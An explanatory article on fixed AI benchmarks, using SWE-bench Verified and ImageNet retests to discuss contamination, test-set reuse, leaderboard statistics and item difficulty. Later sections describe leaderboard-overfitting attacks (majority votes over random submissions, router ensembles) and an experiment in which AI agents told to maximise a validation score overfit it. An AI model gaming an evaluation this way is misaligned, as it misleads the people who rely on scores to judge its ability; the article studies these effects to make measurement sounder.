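# Fixed AI benchmarks: how a closed question set shapes what is measured and what counts as progress

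## What a fixed benchmark is and what its score measures

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers run on many AI systems to compare the results. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as a combination of curated data, specific tasks and measures of success settled beforehand. A benchmark is fixed, or static, when the questions stay the same from one model to the next. The score is usually a percentage, and readers take it as evidence of something much wider than performance on those questions, such as how well a model reasons or programs.

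Fixed benchmarks exist because nobody can test a system on every input it will ever meet, so developers have to use a sample. If each laboratory chose its own sample and marked its own answers, two results could differ because of the systems, the questions or the marking. A shared test removes the last two causes. Machine learning developers usually split their data into a training set, which they may use however they like, and a test set, which they use to rank the finished models. This method became the field's main way of deciding what counts as an advance. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the principle that a new machine learning method wins acceptance largely by beating the best earlier score on a relevant benchmark.

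The best-known case is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network classified the images far more accurately than its rivals, and the result set off the shift to deep learning, which underlies today's systems. In his introduction to an interview with Hardt in Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the journalist John Pavlus pairs ImageNet with a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. That benchmark showed that the AI methods of the day could not outperform plain statistical ones, and the result contributed to a long slump in funding.

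In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He largely agrees with critics that benchmarks narrow research goals, invite gaming, and often predict little about the world outside. Yet systems did improve over the decades that researchers spent competing on them. Hardt attributes this to model rankings being more stable than scores. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on other image collections, although their accuracies changed from one collection to the next. He concedes that this explanation comes in hindsight, and some of the conditions behind it no longer hold. ImageNet's competitors all trained on the same data, whereas each language model developer trains on its own collection of data from the internet.

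### The parts of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, is a good example of the parts of a benchmark because its makers documented almost every step. For a time, announcements of new language models routinely included scores on it. OpenAI, which helped build it, stopped reporting those scores in February 2026 because of faulty tests and leaked answers, as it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

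The questions in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users of a project report bugs or request features there in short texts called issues. A programmer who has a fix submits it as a pull request, which the project's maintainers accept or reject. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from twelve popular projects written in the programming language Python. They kept those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works as intended. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the 2,294 cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

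A year later, 93 software developers screened 1,699 of these tasks for OpenAI. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one of them removed it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 68.3% failed the screening. From the roughly 540 that remained, OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and chose the rest at random to reach 500.

Each of the 500 tasks is an item, the general term for one question or task in a benchmark. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests or the original human-written fix, which is called the reference solution or gold patch. The tests are the grader, which decides whether an answer is correct. In other benchmarks the grader may be an answer key, a person, another model, or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with points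 attached.

SWE-bench Verified uses two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is gone; the other passes on the old code and should go on passing, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. The scoring rule, which assigns points to answers and adds them up, is as plain as it could be. Write s = 1 for an item if every test in both groups passes, and s = 0 otherwise. Then

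score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₅₀₀) / 500.

Each item is therefore worth 0.2 percentage points, regardless of difficulty. A wrong, blank or partly correct answer scores zero.

The score also depends on the software around the model, so strictly speaking it measures the two together. A language model only produces text, so it needs a program, called a scaffold, that carries out its commands to search a project and open and edit files, then returns the results. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a smaller version of the benchmark with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) ran a version of DeepSeek R1 with their own tools and got 33%, while the model's developer had reported 57.6% with a different scaffold.

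Testers have tried to keep the test environment constant, and the default table on the SWE-bench website lists results from models that were all run in the same simple environment. Even so, scores published under the same benchmark name can come from different conditions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page covers 484 of the 500 items, those that work on Epoch's own machines, and records a major upgrade of its scaffold in February 2026.

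### One item, from issue to mark

The item `django__django-11099` began as a bug report about Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. Django includes two checkers that decide whether a username is acceptable. Both compare the name with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which is meant to admit only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. The final `$` matches the end of the text, but in Python it also matches just before a line break at the very end, so the checkers would accept "joe" followed by a line break. Grosse explained the problem in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* and proposed a pattern that begins with `\A` and ends with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text.

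A model being tested gets this text and a copy of Django. It has to find the two checkers among the project's files (SWE-bench projects average about 3,000, not counting tests), decide on a change and submit it as a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add. The human programmer had changed two lines, replacing `$` with `\Z` in each. He left the start of the pattern alone after confirming that the checkers already rejected line breaks there.

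Software then marks the patch without human help. In the procedure that Jimenez and colleagues describe, it resets the project to its state before the fix, installs it, adds the hidden test files and applies the model's patch. If the patch does not fit, the software tries once to repair its format, and if that fails, the item scores 0. Otherwise the software runs the tests and compares the results with a stored list of the tests that pass under the reference solution. A test missing from the results counts as failed.

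The Debian operating system distributes a later copy of the relevant test file, *test_validators.py*, which shows what the model's change has to achieve. Each username checker has one test with a list of good usernames, such as "glenn" or "René", and a list of bad ones, such as "o'connell". The bad names include "trailingnewline" followed by a line break. The checker must accept every good name and raise an error on every bad one. With the old pattern, both tests fail because the checkers accept the name with the line break. The file also tests Django's password rules, such as the default minimum of eight characters. Those tests are unrelated to the bug and should pass both before and after the change.

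Several different patches would pass, including Grosse's own suggestion and a clumsy extra line that rejects any name ending in a line break. Some website owners might prefer a patch that silently removed the line break and accepted the rest of the name, but it would fail because the tests require an error. The result adds either 0 or 1 to the total, as does each of the other 499.

### What the choice of items and grader settles

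The choice of questions determines much of what a benchmark can measure. SWE-bench includes only problems with a fix that maintainers accepted and that came with a test. Jimenez and colleagues also removed items whose tests call a function first named in the human fix, since no solver could guess the name. OpenAI then removed issues with unclear descriptions. These steps make marking fairer, but they also exclude much of what programmers do, such as working out what a vague request means or judging whether a change is worth making.

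Nearly half of the 500 items come from Django, and by Brand and Denain's count, over 80% come from five of the twelve projects. They also cite an Amazon analysis that classes 87% of the items as bug fixes and 9% as feature requests. OpenAI's annotators estimated that 196 of the items would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour. A system that solved everything under an hour and nothing above it would therefore score 91%. These estimates may be too low. When engineers working with the evaluation group METR attempted four items from the under-15-minute class, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four items are too few to be sure, and unfamiliarity with the codebase might explain some of the extra time.

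Changing the filters changes which ability the benchmark tests. SWE-bench Lite, a version that is cheaper to run, leaves out every item whose solution edits more than one file or creates a new one, and every issue shorter than 40 words, according to the SWE-bench website. A high score on Lite is therefore no evidence that a model can coordinate changes across files.

The grader further limits what the score measures. Tests check only how a program behaves on chosen inputs, so how well the code is written doesn't affect the score. When Jimenez and colleagues read some of the early models' patches, they found primitive code that made little use of what the project already offered, while many of the human fixes also tidied the surrounding code and prevented later problems. The tests also don't cover every input. In one item from the algebra library SymPy, a function crashes on a certain expression,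 and the test added with the fix checks exactly that expression. An annotator for OpenAI gave the tests the best possible rating, but a patch that fixed this expression and mishandled a similar one could still pass. Conversely, an otherwise excellent patch can fail one test out of dozens and score the same as no patch. Grading by asking maintainers whether they would accept each patch would measure something else, even with the same 500 issues.

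### Items, training tasks and target tasks

The meaning of any benchmark score depends on three collections of tasks: the benchmark's items, the material the developer trained the model on, and the target tasks, which are the wider range of work people want to draw conclusions about. For SWE-bench Verified, the items are 500 old issues in public Python projects. The training material is typically a very large body of text and code that includes much of GitHub. The target tasks are something like software engineering in general, most of which happens in private codebases. Most technical terms in benchmarking describe whether and how these collections overlap.

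Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in the training data, or somewhere the model can access during the test. OpenAI compares it to showing students the exam paper in advance, which gives them an advantage over those who never saw it even if they don't memorise the answers. A model that could open Django's website while working on the username item would have a similar advantage, because the fix is published there.

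Training on the test task means training on material of the same kind as the benchmark without using its actual questions. It can affect a score in much the same way as training on the questions themselves. Jimenez and colleagues trained on the test task openly. They collected 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes from 37 Python projects outside the twelve in the test and used them to train two models. Nobody would call this cheating, and it may well make a model more useful, but it complicates comparisons between models. In Hardt's exam analogy, a weaker student who has crammed can outscore a better one who has not.

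Test-set reuse means repeatedly choosing between models or methods by their scores on the same questions. It can happen even when none of those questions appear in the training data. If a team builds twenty versions of a scaffold, runs each on the 500 items and publishes the best, some of that version's lead will be luck with those particular items. Statisticians long advised researchers to lock test sets away for this reason, but Hardt observes that machine learning researchers have published them online.

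Transfer is improvement on tasks other than those a model was trained on. How much a rising benchmark score matters depends on how much transfer occurs. If training a model to fix Python bugs also makes it better at designing a payment system in another language, the developer has achieved more than the score gain shows. The improvement is real but small if the training helps only with short bug reports in well-known projects.

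Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For a benchmark, this depends on whether the items represent the target tasks. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem with a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The rooms hold an arbitrary assortment, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. They argue that a finite set of questions similarly cannot represent "language understanding" or "visual understanding". They accept that benchmarks are useful but object to the general claims made for them. Their argument is strongest when the named ability is vague. It is weaker against a specific claim such as "fixes small, well-described bugs in popular Python projects",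 which 500 such bugs can support fairly well.

A test can also resemble the task it is meant to measure and still fail to measure it. Nguyen recalls image classifiers that recognised cows far more readily on grass than on a beach. They had learned to use the background, which works as long as the cows in the test photographs also stand on grass.

Competition can weaken construct validity. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure that becomes a target stops measuring well. Before developers aim at a score, it rises mainly when models get better at the underlying work, so score and ability move together. Once reputations and investment depend on the score, developers look for easier ways to raise it, which may include practice material or a scaffold tuned to the benchmark. The law does not specify how quickly this happens, and the size of the effect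 has to be measured for each benchmark.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close to show which model is better. The standard example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. That is about 13 errors on a test set of 10,000 images, and making only 11 would not be good evidence that a method is better. A benchmark can also saturate well below 100% if some of its items are faulty, because a model can't earn those points by getting better at the task.

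### Public, private and refreshed question sets

Anyone can download the issues, tests and reference solutions in SWE-bench Verified. Outsiders can therefore rerun results and check the items for mistakes, and they have found some. But public items can also end up in models' training data. Half of the benchmark's issues date from 2020 or earlier, and discussions of them have been online ever since. Makers of public sets can protect them a little by putting the files behind a password or by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the files and leave them out of training data. Both measures depend on cooperation, and neither helps when the questions came from public websites.

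The alternative is to write new questions and keep them private. OpenAI recommends this and points to GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, for which experts in each occupation wrote the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. Such sets are expensive, and outsiders have to trust whoever holds the questions because they can't check whether an item they haven't seen is fair. Secrecy also protects only against contamination, so a developer can still train on tasks of the same kind, or submit many versions and keep the best.

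Some makers periodically renew their questions instead, as with LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. Testers can then use only problems that appeared after a model's training ended. Jimenez and colleagues expected SWE-bench to grow this way too, since programmers file new issues every day, but the Verified set has not changed. Renewal makes scores harder to compare over time. If this year's model scores higher than last year's did on a different batch, the new batch may simply be easier, and testers would have to run the old model on the new batch to find out.

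A more ambitious design, the dynamic benchmark, alternates between training models and asking people to write questions the models get wrong, so the test gets harder as the models improve. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* project, Hardt's group modeled this design mathematically and proved that progress can stall after a few rounds.

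## Theory: the question set as a weighted sample, and what repeated use does to it

A benchmark score is an average. Write gᵢ for the grader's mark on item i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ for the item's weight. With n items, the score is

S = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. In SWE-bench Verified each weight is 1/500. A model's performance on the target tasks is also an average, but over different tasks. Each task counts according to how often it comes up in the work somebody cares about, and a good answer is one that this person would accept. Call this average T.

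Two more averages help to explain why S and T differ. Sort all tasks into types, narrow enough that any task of a type can stand for the others. Let pⱼ be the share of type j in the pool from which the makers drew their items, qⱼ its share of the target tasks, and aⱼ the model's average mark on that type from the benchmark's grader. Then P = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … is the model's average over the whole pool, and Q = q₁a₁ + q₂a₂ + … is what the same grader would give it on the target tasks. The gap becomes

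S − T = (S − P) + (P − Q) + (Q − T).

P − Q comes only from the question weights, since P and Q use the same model and grader. Q − T comes from the standard of correctness. Q is too high when tests pass a patch that no maintainer would accept, and wrong answer keys also contribute to Q − T.

S − P combines chance and adaptation to the items. If the developers did not use the items, S equals P on average and any difference is chance. If they trained on the items, or picked the model for its score on them, S is higher than P on average. In principle, one could separate the two effects by repeating the whole development many times, each time with newly drawn items. The average of S − P over the repetitions would be the adaptation, and each repetition's deviation from that average would be chance.

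Training on the test task, by contrast, raises aⱼ for the types that are common in the benchmark, so S and P go up together. If those types are rarer in the target tasks, the gap P − Q widens. New questions from the same pool would not reveal that gap, because the model really has improved on that pool.

### Two models and three types of task

Suppose two models have these success rates on three types of programming task (the numbers are invented):

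| Task type | Model A | Model B | Share of benchmark | Share of target tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bug fixes | 90% | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| New features | 60% | 70% | 15% | 40% |
| Design changes | 30% | 50% | 5% | 20% |

On the benchmark's mix, A averages 0.80 × 90 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.05 × 30 = 82.5%, and B averages 77%. On the target mix, B leads with 70% to A's 66%. A leads by 10 points on bug fixes but trails by 10 on new features and 20 on design changes. It therefore scores higher overall only if the share of bug fixes is larger than the share of new features plus twice the share of design changes. If A were better at all three types, it would score higher than B under any weighting.

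In the same example, suppose A scored 84% on the actual items. On the target tasks, the benchmark's tests would pass 66% of its answers and users would accept 60%. A leaderboard would show only the 84%, which is 24 points higher than the share of answers users would accept. Of those points, 1.5 come from chance or adaptation, 16.5 from weighting and 6 from the difference between the tests' standard and the users'.

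### Chance in the choice of items

A model that solves 400 of 500 items scores 80%. If the makers drew the items independently and at random, the standard error, which is the typical distance between S and P, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. With 30 items, the standard error would be 7.3 points. None of this covers the weights, the standard of correctness or adaptation.

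Benchmark questions are seldom drawn at random. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model that is good at Django tasks gains on more than 200 items at once, so 1.8 points is probably too small if the aim is to generalise to other Python projects.

A benchmark compares two models more precisely than it would if each answered a different set of items, because both answer the same ones. Suppose both score about 80% on 500 items, and on 10% of the items one succeeds where the other fails. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.10 / 500), or 1.4 points. If each model had its own 500 items, the standard error would be 2.5 points.

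Sometimes only the items themselves matter, for example if they are 500 bugs that a company needs fixed. There is then no wider pool to generalise to, so the standard error of 1.8 points no longer applies. The score still varies between runs, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model always solves 350 of the items, never solves 50, and solves each of the other 100 half the time. Its average score is 80%, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. Averaging four runs halves that variation. More runs help much less if the goal is to estimate performance on the pool. In this example, the standard error would never fall below 1.5 points, however many runs were averaged, because the items stay the same.

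### Progress where there are no items

Adding more items drawn in the same way reduces the effect of chance on the score but does not change the weights. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) study weighting by difficulty in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They place each item on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). If s(z) is a model's chance of solving an item of difficulty z, the model's benchmark score is the average of s(z) over all the items. If most items have a difficulty near 0.2, the score therefore mostly measures performance on items of about that difficulty.

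They estimated difficulties for 25 benchmarks with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The simplest form of the theory assumes that a model's chance of solving an item depends only on the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. For most of the benchmarks, 12 language models of very different sizes attempted every item several times, and the researchers estimated all the abilities and difficulties together.

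Sun and colleagues measure uneven weighting by calculating how far the items would have to move along the difficulty scale, on average, to match a chosen target distribution. If one model's lead over another changes with difficulty at a rate of at most L, the lead on the benchmark and the lead under the target distribution differ by at most L times that average distance. For MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the distance from an even spread is 0.164. If the lead changes by no more than 50 points over the full scale, the two leads can differ by up to 8.2 points, so a model that leads by more than that on the benchmark would still lead under the even spread. They propose the even spread as a neutral default for when nobody knows which difficulties matter, but don't claim that it is always right.

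A benchmark can miss progress completely if the progress falls in a stretch of the difficulty scale with no items. Suppose training raises a model's success rate from 20% to 70% on tasks in such a stretch and changes nothing elsewhere. The model's chance of solving each benchmark item stays the same, so the results follow the same distribution as before, and no statistical test can detect the improvement, however many runs it uses. If G is the width of the widest stretch without items, an improvement that covers a stretch wider than G must include at least one item, so enough runs will eventually reveal it.

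Eight of the 25 benchmarks have an empty stretch of at least a tenth of the scale. Some of these benchmarks are very small, such as the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, where the gap G is 0.179. But HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, has a gap almost as wide.

The theorem describes a worst case. Training that helps with tasks of difficulty 0.55 will usually help a little at 0.45 and 0.65 too, where the benchmark may have items. The scale runs from each benchmark's easiest item to its hardest, so it can't measure progress beyond the hardest item. It also has only one dimension, because the researchers' attempts to fit several did not give stable results. A programming benchmark could cover every level of difficulty and still contain nothing about security.

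Sun and colleagues propose filling the gaps with new items, using a method called BenchFill that targets the difficulty at the midpoint of the widest gap. A language model rewrites existing items of similar difficulty, the original test models attempt the new versions to measure their difficulty, and the best candidates become the starting point for the next round. Another model checks the answers, and at least three human experts review each chosen item. In a test on eight benchmarks, adding three items to each benchmark reduced the combined width of its three largest gaps by 33% on average, compared with 18% when the items to rewrite were picked at random.

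They also tried to correct the weights by removing items from crowded parts of the scale. For each of eight mathematics benchmarks, they compared its ranking of models with the ranking from the other seven. Removing the crowded items raised the average rank correlation from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing items at random barely changed it. Most of the gain came from a few benchmarks, and three of the eight did not improve. Agreement with other mathematics benchmarks is weak evidence that a ranking would hold for mathematical work in general, since all eight may share the same faults.

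### Many models on the same items

So far the calculations have treated each model as if nobody had chosen it for its score. Now suppose k models take the same test. For one model fixed in advance, the chance that its score differs from its pool average by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n), by a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that this happens to at least one of k models is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2k·exp(−2ε²n), as Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, explain. Setting this to 5% gives

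ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n).

With n = 500, the margin is 6.1 points for one model, 9.1 points for 100 models and only 11.4 points for 10,000 models. Without constants, the error grows as √(log k / n), where k is the number of models. This gives 9.6 points for k = 100.

This argument fails once developers use earlier scores to decide what to submit next. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes machine learning competitions in which teams can submit repeatedly and see their score on the same hidden data each time. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that tuning models on the test set is common outside competitions too. The later models then depend on the items, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to them. In the worst case the error grows as √(k / n), which is about 45 points for n = 500 and k = 100.

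Blum and Hardt show how an attack that needs no skill can produce an error of that order. For example, an attacker could submit 100 sets of random answers to a test of 500 yes-or-no questions, keep the sets that scored at least 50%, and then answer each question as the majority of those sets did. The kept sets agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a normal approximation, the combined answers would score about 60% on the test, but 50% on new questions. Picking the best of the 100 random sets would give about 56%. With 1,000 sets, the best would score about 57% and the vote about 79%.

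A counting argument shows that the error can't grow much faster than it does under this attack. On n items, an exact score can take n + 1 values. A developer with a fixed plan for choosing each submission based on the earlier scores could therefore end up at any of (n + 1)^(k−1) final submissions. These can all be listed before anyone sees the items, so the bound for models fixed in advance applies to the whole list. The logarithm of the list's length is about k·log n, so the error is at most of the order of √(k·log n / n).

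### Limiting what a leaderboard reveals

The counting argument also suggests giving developers less information. Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism keeps a record of the best score so far. When a new submission beats the record by more than a set margin η, the leaderboard publishes its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, as the new record. Otherwise it shows the old record again, so the developer learns only that the submission did not beat the record by more than η.

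The attack on yes-or-no questions mostly fails against this leaderboard because nearly all the random submissions get the same reply, so the attacker can't tell which ones did slightly better than chance. The proof counts the possible sequences of replies. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and every new record improves by at least η, so there can be only about 1/η records. A list of which submissions set a record, with their scores, describes the whole history in roughly (1/η)·log(k/η) bits. This is far fewer than a list of k exact scores would take, so there are far fewer possible final submissions.

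A smaller η makes the published scores more exact but reveals more information. With the best choice of η, the error is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). For n = 500 and k = 100, ignoring constants, this bound is 21 points, compared with 45 for exact scores. With 10,000 submissions it rises to only 26 points, while the worst-case bound for exact scores exceeds 100 points and is therefore uninformative.

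Blum and Hardt also tested a version that sets the margin automatically. Under their attack on 4,000 hidden labels, scores on an ordinary leaderboard became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance alone would produce. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest hosted on the website Kaggle, and the Ladder ranked them almost the same as the original leaderboard had. In *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), Hardt improved on the cube-root error and explained that further progress would be hard because it would also improve the best known methods for a more general problem that had resisted recent efforts.

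Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use an even stricter version, in which the developer learns only whether a submission beat the record. Their formula includes the constants. For 500 items, 100 submissions and at most seven records, it guarantees with 95% confidence that the seventh record holder's score is within about 16 points of its pool average. This holds for any strategy the developer uses, but the margin is too wide to separate two good models.

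### Why ordinary development may do less harm

Most developers aren't trying to reconstruct hidden answers, and the measured effects of reuse are usually far below the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* reports little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than one hundred Kaggle competitions. Blum and Hardt suggest that many developers follow the Ladder without knowing it. Developers who check only whether a new model clearly beats the old one use little of the information in a score.

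Another explanation is that competing models are alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. When the choice of images happens to favour one model, it usually favours similar models too. A hundred similar models therefore have far fewer than a hundred separate chances of a lucky score, but the simple bound counts each model as a separate chance.

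Mania and colleagues calculated how much this similarity helps on ImageNet's 50,000 test images. The simple bound allows testing 257,397 models, fixed in advance, before the risk that any score is off by more than 1 point reaches 5%. Taking similarity into account allows about four times as many. With 500 items, no such guarantee is possible even for one model, since its standard error is 1.8 points. These figures don't cover models chosen in response to earlier scores. Mania and colleagues proved that similarity can help there too, but only if the models a developer might have submitted, after any sequence of scores, are sufficiently alike. They left open whether models for tasks other than image classification are as similar.

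The kind of answer a benchmark requires also affects how easy it is to overfit. The voting attack can use random guesses on yes-or-no questions because they are right half the time, but random patches would score zero on SWE-bench. Mania and colleagues cite evidence that a larger number of possible answers makes overfitting harder, and they expect several such explanations to be true at once.

Bertran and colleagues tested the idea that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. If so, a developer is in effect choosing from a short list, no matter how many scores guided the choice. They had AI agents develop machine learning models for eight datasets, using scores on a validation set (data set aside for comparing models) as feedback. Another agent then condensed each successful strategy into at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent tried to reproduce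 each result using only that description and the training data, and it came within 5% of the original or did better in 38 of 41 cases.

They also gave agents full access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. None of those 38 validation results could be reproduced from a description, even one 128 tokens long.

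This supports the explanation but gives no useful guarantee for a small benchmark. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the formal bound for a 32-token description and 500 items is about 62 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. The bound also fails if the agent saw the test data during its original training, since that information doesn't have to pass through the description.

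The comparison with the Ladder works less well when a leaderboard can rank submissions in more than one way. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) analyses leaderboards that report several criteria and let users choose how to weight them. A submission that sets no record under one weighting may set one under another, so many more submissions can reveal something about the items. With a fixed number of criteria, the number of items needed to score k submissions reliably still grows only with log k. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k, the number of items needed grows with √k. For 10,000 submissions, log k is about 9 and √k is 100.

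Allouah and Duchi then used stored results to attack four collections of language model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of routers, programs that send each question to one of two language models, in this case at random. They then combined the routers that the leaderboard had marked as improvements into a final router by majority vote. The final router came first on the reused questions in 88% to 100% of the trials when the leaderboard showed results for each task, and in 1% to 76%, depending on the benchmark, when it showed only new records in the overall average. It never came first on the questions held back. Nobody develops models this way, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem.

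## Retests with newly written questions

A retest checks how much a benchmark score depends on the particular questions. Researchers write or collect new questions using the original procedure, run the same models on both sets, and compare the models' scores and rankings. The rankings may hold even when the scores change. That is enough for a reader who only wants to know which model is better, but not for one who takes a score of 90% to mean that a model gets nine answers in ten right.

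Call a model's score on the new items S′, and its average over the pool they came from P′. In the notation of the previous section,

S − S′ = (S − P) + (P − P′) + (P′ − S′).

The difference between a model's score on the old questions (S) and its score on the new ones (S′) has three parts. The first is S − P, where P is the model's expected score on fresh questions written by the original recipe. This part combines chance with adaptation to the old questions, and adaptation is usually what retesters want to find. The second is P − P′, where P′ is the expected score on questions written by the retesters' version of the recipe. It depends on how well they copied the original, and it is zero if the old and new questions are equally hard for the model and positive if the new ones are harder. The third, P′ − S′, is only chance, since no developer has worked with the new questions. With enough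 questions, chance becomes small, but one model's scores can't separate adaptation from difficulty.

Comparing many models helps show why scores fall on a retest. Harder questions should lower every model's score, while memorised answers help only the models that memorised them. If the cause is test-set reuse, the newest models' scores should fall the most, because researchers chose those models after the most rounds of testing on the same questions.

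New questions of the same kind can't reveal training on the test task, because that training raises S, P and P′ together.

### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2018, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same test images for almost a decade. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, was small enough for many teams to try many variants, so it seemed especially exposed to test-set reuse. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected new test images and ran a broad range of deep learning models on them. Accuracy fell 4 to 10 percentage points, though newer models lost less than older ones.

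Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, then tested more models and added ImageNet. They drew 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the larger collection that its makers had used, and two graduate students on the team replaced the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they returned to the photo site Flickr for 10,000 new images, considering only pictures uploaded in a similar period to the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw grids of 48 candidates and picked those that showed a named object, much as earlier workers had done.

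Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. On an easier measure that allows five guesses per image, the best score fell from 96% to 90%, roughly the best score of five years earlier.

The order hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first. On ImageNet, the leader fell to third place and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images. A straight line predicts a model's new ImageNet accuracy well from its old one:

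new = 1.11 × old − 20.2.

Two models that scored 70% and 80% on the old images would score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones, so a 10-point lead would grow to about 11 points. On CIFAR-10 the slope of the line is 1.69, so the same lead would grow to about 17 points.

### Why harder images are the likelier cause

Chance can't explain drops this large, since the 95% margin of error for 10,000 images is at most about one point. If test-set reuse were the cause, some of the newer models' gains would have disappeared on the new images, and the slope would be below 1. Because both slopes are above 1, Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder for the models.

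They also showed how easily a test set's difficulty can shift. Each candidate image had a selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. The researchers built three ImageNet test sets from the same candidates, using a different selection frequency rule for each, and removed wrongly labelled images from all three.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
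|---|---|---|
| Same spread of frequencies as the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected images in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The main results above come from the set in the first row. All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same source, yet accuracy differs by 14 points between the first and the last, about the same as the gap between the best and worst modern neural networks in the study. Selecting pictures a little more strictly for clarity could have given the same models much higher published scores.

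But selection frequency doesn't explain everything. The original images had an average frequency of 0.71 among the same workers, so by this measure the set in the first row should have been no harder than the original. Recht and colleagues did not find out what made the new set's images difficult. In a small experiment with CIFAR-10, people had no significant extra trouble with the new images that were hardest for the models.

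The researchers also offered a simple mathematical picture of how a change in difficulty could preserve the ranking. Suppose each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier's accuracy is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If only the mean difficulty μ changes, the number inside Φ falls by the same amount for every classifier.

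This can be checked against the accuracies in the paper's main table. For the seven CIFAR-10 models, the number falls by between 0.42 and 0.48, although their original accuracies range from 85.6% to 98.4%. For the eight ImageNet models, it falls by between 0.31 and 0.36. A uniform rise in difficulty fits these results well and explains the slopes without assuming that newer models are better at handling new images. A very accurate model loses fewer points from the same shift because fewer images are near the limit of its ability.

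Recht and colleagues present the formula as an illustration and don't claim it is the true mechanism. They also leave open one form of overfitting. If years of tuning had raised every model's score by about the same amount, the results would look much the same. They wrote that ruling this out would probably take new items drawn from exactly the same pool as the old ones.

### Unused test data on Kaggle

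Kaggle competitions supply unused test items by splitting the test data in two. Participants see their scores on the public part after each submission, but the private part decides the final ranking, and they see those scores only at the end. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out that the private data follow the same distribution as the public data, which a rebuilt image collection can't guarantee. The term for a difference between distributions, P − P′, is therefore zero, and any consistent drop in scores from the public part to the private part must come from adaptation.

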